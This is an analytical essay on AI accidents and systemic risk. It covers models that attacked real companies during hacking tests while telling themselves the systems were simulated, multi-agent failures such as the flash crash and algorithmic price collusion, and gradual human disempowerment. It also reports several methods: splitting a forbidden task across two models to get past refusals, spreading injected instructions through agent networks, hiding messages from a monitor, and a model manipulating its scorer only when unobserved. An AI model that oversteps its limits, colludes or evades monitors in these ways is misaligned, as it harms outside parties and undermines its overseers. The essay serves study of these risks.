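The two fullest accounts differ on how widespread the fault was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which engineers gave the invented company a name that turned out to match a real web address. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name. If Anthropic is right, checking names more carefully would have prevented one of the three incidents, and the open internet connection was the more important fault.

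Applied to these accounts, Leveson's questions turn up a false belief at each level.

| | Belief | What might have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The exercise had no internet access | Checking every connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs live |
| **Irregular** | No real organisation used the invented name | Repeating the name check before each run |
| **The model** | Everything it could reach was part of a simulation, according to its written reasoning | Instructions stating which systems it was allowed to attack |

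The third row has since become less certain. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, withdrew much of that judgement. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real and had tended to interpret it in ways that let them continue. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and also found recklessness. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

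The explanation of the Chernobyl accident changed in the other direction. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they revised their report to give much more weight to the reactor's design. In both cases the first explanation was incomplete because it drew on early evidence, and an investigator who stopped there would have recommended too narrow a remedy.

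### What did the developers fail to notice?

The longest delay was in detection. The July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it about seven months after it happened, in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. US Representative Greg Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the earlier incidents. The published accounts support him insofar as Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. But it started within two days, and the Berkeley school would praise learning quickly from another organisation's accident.

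The UK's AI Security Institute did better at detection. It had deliberately given models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and some of them exceeded the limits it had set. According to OpenAI, which had a model involved, security monitoring revealed the activity on 28 July and the institute contained it within about an hour. The case also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' general point better than Challenger does, because a government institute has no product to rush to market.

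Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. In April it had begun a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. Reason would call this gap a latent condition. Another had lasted longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

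Vaughan's theory doesn't fit the open internet connection well, because neither company knew about it, so nobody could have grown used to it. The theory better fits another admission in the August post. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of simulated tasks with rewards, called training environments, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. This would be evidence of normalisation if reviewers had become more willing to dismiss flags over time, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they had.

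Google saw no need to announce the incidents publicly, because its model had stopped each time without damaging the companies and because, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported, its safety checks had worked as intended. NASA's engineers were similarly reassured by the second ring. A high-reliability organisation would treat the same event as a near miss. METR (2026) did so after two minor attacks on its own systems; it disclosed them and spent more on security. Google made sure the three companies knew, and it may have learned a good deal in private, but other developers can't learn from incidents they don't hear about.

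The companies were under pressure to produce. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and Anthropic added training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. Neither company says that a rival's launch set the pace. Meta's case became public in the same week that it released its first AI coding agent, which Fortune (2026) described as an entry into one of the industry's hottest races, but the timing alone doesn't show that haste caused the misconfiguration.

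Perrow's theory explains the incidents least well. The runs Anthropic examined lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to step in if a monitor had raised an alarm. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. These accidents were preventable, which counts in favour of the Berkeley school, though Irregular warns that existing safeguards may not be enough for stronger models.

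### What makes an AI laboratory different?

An AI developer belongs with research firms on Perrow's chart, where interactions are complex but coupling is loose. Anthropic could freeze changes to its training environments for about a month in April while it repaired them, but the operators of an overheating reactor can't pause like that. Coupling becomes much tighter once a model's actions reach the outside world. In one of the incidents, harmful software a model had put online ran on 15 outside systems in roughly an hour.

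Copying makes rare faults harder to notice before they do harm. The July review found trouble in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a team that watched 1,000 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The real runs were not independent, since four of the six attacked the same target, but rare faults are still hard to catch. Developers run tests by the thousand, so a fault too rare to show up in a careful trial can still occur in normal use. Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking exercise contain a lot of suspicious behaviour even when nothing has gone wrong.

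Because models can be copied, investigators can also restart one from a chosen moment in an accident, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently. NASA never had this option. Anthropic did this, and the results changed its view of what had gone wrong. One model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, which looked reassuring in July, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Tests in a simulated accident are less conclusive, because a model may recognise that the accident is simulated.

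Developers understand their components much less well than the navy understands its aircraft. Leveson's method requires someone to specify what safe behaviour is and what would enforce it. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, and its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. Poor understanding can also lead one safeguard to repeat another's error. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the records and found that it would probably have missed the worst incident, because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

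These theories fit least well when the AI system acts on its own. In Reason's model, an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up by chance. A model trained to keep trying until it finishes a task may find a gap that chance would rarely expose. Anthropic notes that hacking exercises in particular favour persistence and working around obstacles. A defence that would stop nearly all ordinary accidents may therefore be much less effective against an agent that makes thousands of attempts.

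If Vaughan is right that insiders stop seeing what they have come to accept, outsiders need access to a company's routine work as well as to its finished models. Anthropic has granted some of this access. It agreed to let METR investigate the incidents, with access to records and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. But Irregular was an outsider too, and evaluators can rush and make false assumptions like any other organisation. METR's investigation was initially set for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

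## How can systems that each work as intended fail together?

An organisation that avoids all the failings described so far can still release a program that does harm when it interacts with another organisation's program. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round, more than tenfold in ten rounds, until the book cost about $24 million. Neither bookseller could have found the fault by studying its own program, because the fault lay in the product of the two multipliers.

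This is an interaction failure, a harm that several systems produce together although each does what its makers built it to do.

### What the agents want, and what people want from them

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents (systems that pursue goals with some independence) by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

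| Failure | The agents' goals | Should they cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars pull over to opposite sides and block an ambulance |
| **Conflict** | Different, but not wholly opposed | Yes | Agents that manage rival fishing fleets empty a lake |
| **Collusion** | Different or the same | No | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

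Researchers tested the ambulance case with GPT-3.5, an early language model. They trained one copy to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two trained copies failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that two models can each learn a rule correctly and still fail together, but not how often conventions would clash on real roads, because its design guaranteed a clash.

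"Conflict" here means any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. It includes war, overfishing and the race in which developers A and B both skip their testing. In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

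Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, because agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can pursue clashing or harmful goals more effectively.

Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on whose interests one considers. Petrol stations would welcome cooperation between their pricing programs, but their customers would object. Collusion is an externality in the sense that it harms people outside the group that cooperates.

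Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and its entries overlap.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | A buyer's agent cannot tell whether a used car is sound, so a good car goes unsold |
| **Network effects** | A flaw in one popular model appears in thousands of agents built on it |
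| **Selection pressures** | Users copy the agents that win, including those that win by deceit |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Two pricing programs react to each other until a textbook costs $24 million |
| **Commitment and trust** | An automatic system for nuclear retaliation deters attack, but nobody can call it off after a false alarm |
| **Emergent agency** | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and making chemicals together produce a new poison |
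| **Multi-agent security** | An attacker splits a forbidden task among several models, none of which would do all of it |

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented interaction failure took place in the US financial markets. The two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report later that year:

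1. Share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts. These programs avoid large holdings, so they soon began selling too. From 2:41 the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
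3. Few other buyers remained, so the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their purchases exceeded their sales by only about 200.
4. All this passing back and forth increased the volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster.
5. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many automated traders stopped trading altogether. Some shares briefly sold for a cent, and others for $100,000.

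The fourth step is feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders raise the volume to 30,000 by trading with one another, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers. The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which is reasonable on most days.

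At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped the fall by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling between the programs long enough to break the loop. Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

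Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found from records of individual trades that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the preceding days. These traders did not cause the crash, but they made it worse by competing with other traders for the few remaining buyers. This fits the definition of an interaction failure well, since the same behaviour had been harmless earlier that week.

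The exchange objected that the mutual fund's sales were a small part of the day's volume and that it made more than half of them while prices were recovering. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Such orders can push prices down by making sellers look more numerous than they are. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The crash may therefore have had a malicious participant, but his orders could do so much damage only because of how other people's programs responded.

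### How a more accurate tool can make everyone worse off

Programs can also fail together without reacting to one another, if they share a weakness. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, sharing one program made simultaneous failure far more likely but left the average number of failures unchanged. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a tool can make the average result worse too, even if the tool is more accurate than what it replaces. ("Monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety.)

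Suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one person from a pool that contains a single outstanding applicant. Each firm's staff recognise the outstanding applicant 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's staff. Both firms can buy a program that recognises the applicant 80 per cent of the time, but it gives them both the same answer. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, with firm 1's chance first.

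| | Firm 2 uses its staff | Firm 2 uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its staff** | 42%, 42% | 36%, 56% |
| **Firm 1 uses the program** | 56%, 36% | 40%, 40% |

If both firms rely on staff, the firm that chooses first succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The other firm succeeds in 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or 24 per cent of the total, so each firm averages 42 per cent. If both use the program, the first firm succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second never does, because the program repeats its mistake, so each firm averages 40 per cent.

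Firm 1 is more likely to hire the outstanding applicant if it uses the program, whatever firm 2 does. Its chance is 56 per cent rather than 42 if firm 2 relies on its staff, and 40 per cent rather than 36 if firm 2 uses the program. The same is true for firm 2, so both buy the program, and the chance that either hires the applicant falls from 84 to 80 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between developers A and B, although neither firm has been careless. The chance is highest, at 92 per cent, when one firm uses the program and the other relies on its staff, because their mistakes are then independent.

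The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that both firms lose any applicant the program misses. Real programs rank people, so a second firm can often hire someone whom the program wrongly ranked second. Kleinberg and Raghavan model such rankings and prove that the same paradox can occur under two conditions. A firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and it must prefer its competitor to be less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate program that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

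The loss may be very small. In one of their examples, with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets a value of about 0.551 with the program and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4 per cent. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and with 15 applicants and another pattern of errors, sharing can help. If the program is much better than the staff, everyone gains, as they would in the table if it were right 90 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

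Average quality is probably not the main reason to worry about monoculture. An applicant whom the shared program underrates may be rejected by every employer, even if the employers barely notice a loss. Both this concern and the risk of simultaneous failure apply to AI agents, because many of them are built on a few underlying models.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Companies collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to. Each avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to retaliate. Economists long debated whether pricing programs could learn to do this by themselves.

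Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller was a program that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, raises the scores of prices that prove profitable, and usually picks the price with the highest score. It also tries random prices, but less often over time. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only the prices from the previous round. The programs had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

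In the main version, each unit cost 1 to make, ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a perfect cartel would have charged about 1.92. The programs typically settled on prices that earned them 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. In the baseline experiment, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

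High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. This retaliation made the first cut unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from undercutting.

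Critics doubt that these results apply to real markets. The programs often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take centuries for a shop that changed its prices daily. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and found "no immediate reason for alarm". Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that apparent collusion may occur because the programs stop trying new prices before they discover that competing would be profitable. If so, better programs might collude less. The forced-price-cut experiment is evidence against this explanation in Calvano and colleagues' market, but doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

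Language models make the objection about time much weaker because they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and profits and wrote notes about their plans. They soon set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect. Agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit charged more than agents with an added reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The agents' notes suggested that they charged more partly to avoid a price war.

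This is strong evidence that collusion does not require a dishonest instruction, since any shopkeeper might ask for long-run profit. It is weaker evidence about actual shops, which face more competitors and less predictable customers. Because the result depends on how the instruction is worded, careful wording may be an easy precaution, although a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to adopt it.

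Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software around 2017. Where only two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software, but did not rise if only one did. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, a single adopter should have gained too. The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see which stations had the software, and inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

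Competition law is poorly prepared for this because it mainly prohibits agreements, and two programs that separately learn that high prices are profitable may not have made one. Hammond and colleagues note that intent to collude may also be hard to attribute to a simple program.

### Lost facts and infectious messages

Other experiments with language models show small faults growing as they pass through a group. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could correctly answer about 96 per cent of factual questions about the articles from the original text, but fewer than 60 per cent from the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost, on average, roughly 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept. Some of the loss was probably harmless, because a humorous version may leave out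 a date without saying anything false.

Harmful instructions can spread much faster. Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of up to a million agents that exchanged images and text. One doctored image was enough to start an attack that each compromised agent passed on during ordinary conversation. The number of rounds needed to reach every agent grew logarithmically with the size of the network. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles each round, it grows from one to more than a million in 20 rounds, and a network twice as large takes only one more round.

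An attacker can also get around safeguards by combining models. Jones and colleagues (2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that did not. When they asked for code with a security hole, each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When they gave the difficult but harmless parts to the capable model and the harmful parts to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The capable model's safeguard worked as intended, since every request it accepted was harmless by itself.

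These models are all several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Newer models may preserve more facts, but they may also be better at cooperating against their developers' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Observed, simulated or imagined

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the organisation behind the February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, acknowledged in its summary, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Two later taxonomies extend the list of risks but add less to the evidence.

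In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) identify risks mainly by constructing scenarios. In one scenario, AI agents trade power in an electricity grid, and the risks include herding (many agents buying or selling at once), tacit collusion, chaotic prices, and agents developing their own ways of communicating. In the other, AI agents interacting in a welfare system might end up rating people by their behaviour, although nobody designed them to.

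*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that behave well alone may come to collude through their interactions. The paper supports this with other researchers' experiments, including simulated markets in which language-model agents divided the products between them instead of competing.

"Drift" is a slightly misleading name for this, because an agent told to maximise profit is still following its instructions when it finds that high prices are profitable. Pierucci and colleagues themselves write that such collusion comes from agents successfully pursuing the goals they were given. The fault lies in instructions that omit customers' interests, so making the agents more obedient would not correct it.

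The risks in all three works rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Risk | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Herding and feedback in markets | The flash crash and the $24 million textbook | Observed, with much simpler programs |
| Tacit collusion | German petrol prices and simulated markets | Inferred from market data, and experiments |
| Infectious instructions | Simulated networks of language models | Experiments |
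| Secret messages between models | GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor in 26 per cent of attempts | Experiments |
| Chaotic behaviour | Mathematical models of simple learning programs | Theory |
| A group that acquires goals of its own | Comparisons with insects, such as termites that build a mound no single termite could plan | Analogy |
| Unplanned rating of welfare claimants | A constructed story | Scenario |

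The last three rows deserve less confidence than the rest, but a scenario can still be useful if it leads to a test. For example, the operator of a power grid could run trading agents in a simulation and look for herding before connecting them to real power stations. It is harder to see what would count as evidence for or against the claim that a group has goals of its own. Hammond and colleagues call this subject speculative and say they know of no case among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk.

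### What a test of one system leaves out

Developers mostly test their models one at a time, which cannot show that models that are safe alone will be safe together. To find the booksellers' problem, a tester would have needed both programs, or at least both multipliers.

Testing every possible group is not feasible either. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more. That count leaves out how the systems are connected and how many copies of each are running. Agents may also behave differently after they learn or their developers update them, so a group that passes its test may later fail.

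Some safety methods depend on several models interacting. Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, which works only if the monitor doesn't collude with the other model and isn't manipulated by it. Hammond and colleagues tested the risk of manipulation by training a small model, Llama 2, on documents that described how to manipulate language models. The trained model then wrote film reviews for another model to score, and tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases. It never did so when told that a human would score the reviews, so a test with human judges would have missed the behaviour.

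Joint tests would help, but they require competitors to share models they would rather keep secret. Government institutes could run the tests for them. Regulators can also reduce the need for joint tests by limiting how systems affect one another, for example with automatic pauses in trading or rules against updating too many systems at once. Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of what each agent may do, what others can observe about it, and which actions bring penalties. A companion paper applies the idea to collusion in a simulated market.

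Tests of a single system are most informative about limits that hold whatever other systems do. If either bookseller's program had capped its price at $500, the textbook's price would have stopped rising soon after reaching that level. The program's maker could have tested that cap without knowing anything about the other seller.

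## Can humans lose influence without any single failure?

In most of the cases described so far, somebody was able to step in. The futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days. Some researchers worry about a slower process, called gradual disempowerment, that would take away people's ability to step in. Humans would lose influence over institutions as AI replaced the human work those institutions depend on. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any company doing something its competitors wouldn't do. Nobody has observed the whole process, so the case for it rests on argument, historical comparison and invented stories.

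### Getting what one can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives an early account of how humans could lose influence without any single failure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that catastrophe will come from a malicious system that suddenly overpowers everyone. He expects goals that are easy to measure to win out more and more over goals that are not, because machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to score the attempt.

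Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report half of them, and the police want to reduce the number of reports. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall from 500 to 450. If they instead make the complaint form so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims finish it, reports fall to 400, but all 1,000 burglaries still happen. An AI system rewarded for fewer reports would make the form tedious. A cynical police chief could do the same without AI, but a machine that tries millions of strategies would find more such shortcuts, including some that nobody recognises as shortcuts.

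People could repair the measure for a while, for example by surveying victims. In Christiano's story, the repairs eventually become too complicated for people to design, so AI systems design them, and those systems also pursue something measurable. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. When investors try to do good with their money, their advisers merely convince them that they are succeeding. People do get richer for some time, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no moment when everyone recognises the failure.

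*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this is likely enough to worry about. It says the argument depends on the gap between easy and hard goals being much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, a premise that needs support. Christiano explains why the gap might widen but does not measure it. The GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' approval, is a small example of what he feared. But OpenAI corrected it, which is equally consistent with the early, manageable stage of his story and with the later stages never happening.

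### The same ending with a different cast

Christiano's story depends on what AI systems learn to pursue, while *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) puts more weight on the competition around them. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

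Critch's main example is the production web of automated companies, a story he tells in several versions. The order in which software replaces managers and engineers varies, and banks fall behind in one version but automate themselves in another. Humanity dies out in every version because companies that automate outcompete those that don't. Critch in effect changes all the actors, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagined one person behaving differently.

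Critch and Russell later condensed the story into four steps. The pressures in the last column come from both tellings.

| Step | What happens | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | AI spreads while it helps its users | Companies whose software recommends more profitable decisions pull ahead |
| **Handover** | People gradually give AI systems control of companies | Automated companies work faster and more cheaply, and prefer to deal with others that are as fast |
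| **No agreement** | People cannot agree when, or how much, to slow down | Countries with loose rules attract automated companies, so strict countries relax their rules or fall behind |
| **Closed loop** | Companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight supply one another and no longer need people | Protecting people brings these companies no business, so farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down |

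At first, goods become cheap, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Board members of the automated companies can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, so shutting them down would bring decades of hardship at best.

Critch tells several stories that end the same way, but that doesn't show that the real outcome would depend as little on the details. The last step in the stories also needs more explanation, because an automated company that served its shareholders would presumably keep them supplied with food and air. Either the AI systems have stopped doing what their owners want, which is the familiar problem of misaligned AI, or the owners have given up control for some other reason.

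Competition over speed could lead humans to give up influence gradually. A board that reviews its automated chief executive's decisions every week may lose business to one that does so once a year. Each board therefore allows longer gaps between reviews, while wishing that the others would not. If each concession leaves a board with 99 per cent of the influence it had before, a hundred concessions leave it with 37 per cent of its original influence. This would be a collective-action problem even if the software were fairly obedient, but it would require boards to keep conceding after the harms had become obvious.

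### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of why owners and citizens might lose influence. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions could not run without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

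| | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People do most of the work and spend their wages on what they want | Companies use AI instead, and people have less to spend |
| **Culture** | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them | AI systems create ideas, choose among them and pass them on |
| **State** | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI profits, and AI staffs the offices and security forces |

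Companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. AI systems can work without rest, and copying one costs far less than training another expert. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but not for software. Expecting this change could speed it up. A firm that expects AI to do its accounts in five years has little reason to train accountants now, so it will have few available if it needs them later.

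Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI then raises output tenfold, while the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. They are relatively disempowered because their spending now directs a much smaller part of the economy, even though they receive 100 units. Their disempowerment would become absolute if their share fell to 3 per cent, since they would receive only 30 units and might struggle to meet basic needs, especially if automated companies bid up the price of land and energy.

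The cultural argument has a small precedent. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was slight. Because people did much of the work of spreading the persona, the case shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not that they can sustain one without us.

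For the state, the best evidence comes from countries that live on oil or similar income, which political scientists call rentier states. Some have argued that governments can more easily ignore their citizens' wishes when they don't need their taxes. Norway is an exception, although it was already a democracy when it found oil and still taxes its people. Even a rentier state needs human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove that check too, so the comparison may understate the danger.

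### When one institution cannot correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence each other in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones, so the state may not repair the economy, and voters may not repair the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to sway both governments and public opinion.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes the companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but the economic problem has become a political one, because they now rely for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they may read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government, but would leave it more exposed to any cultural changes AI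 had caused.

These examples show only that a remedy can shift the burden. Giving people shares in the companies instead of a monthly payment would leave them somewhat less dependent on the government's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them alone could fall behind others. They admit that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

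### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual disempowerment need not involve a collapse, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes slow damage that ends in one. She defines a *decisive* existential risk as an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that kills everyone because people might interrupt its production of paperclips. An *accumulative* risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger may be small. A power grid with five spare stations can survive a storm that knocks out one, but if years of neglect have used up the spares, the same storm can black out the country.

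*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the scenario Kasirzadeh builds from this idea, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually converge. Researchers have often treated such harms as separate from existential risk, and her hypothesis describes a possible connection between the two. Grey and Segerie use the same distinction to sort systemic risks, and class mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI as accumulative. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Societies absorb many disruptions, and without a threshold researchers cannot use the hypothesis to identify the ones that matter.

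Her account differs from Kulveit and colleagues', but the two are easily confused. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as damage that builds up until a critical event, but its flowchart follows people who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. These problems need different remedies, because reserves and backup systems help a society withstand a shock but don't restore workers' bargaining power.

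### Would owners and voters lose control?

People would still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders have a legal claim on profits whether or not they work, and many retired people already live on such income. Governments have armies and police forces, and they regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human survival. If a few powerful states control most of the world's advanced AI, only those states need to agree to slow it down.

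Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy was very wealthy when the industrial revolution began, but owning much of the old economy didn't stop it from losing power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also outlast real power. The British government still acts in the king's name, although he doesn't make its decisions. Both examples are good evidence that property and titles don't guarantee influence. But neither aristocrats nor kings ended up starving, and the power they lost went to other people, so the examples support relative disempowerment much better than absolute.

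### Could aligned AI prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that culture could become more dangerous once humans are no longer economically necessary, but questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent. If AI reliably did what they wanted, it could give them more effective control over their lives, as a good lawyer does for a client, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. It could also warn users that a policy would leave people powerless and negotiate with other people's AI systems to prevent that.

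In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to make AI serve its users, because those users would voluntarily give it more and more power. Kulveit and colleagues also think that aligning individual systems is insufficient, though one of their proposals is AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition.

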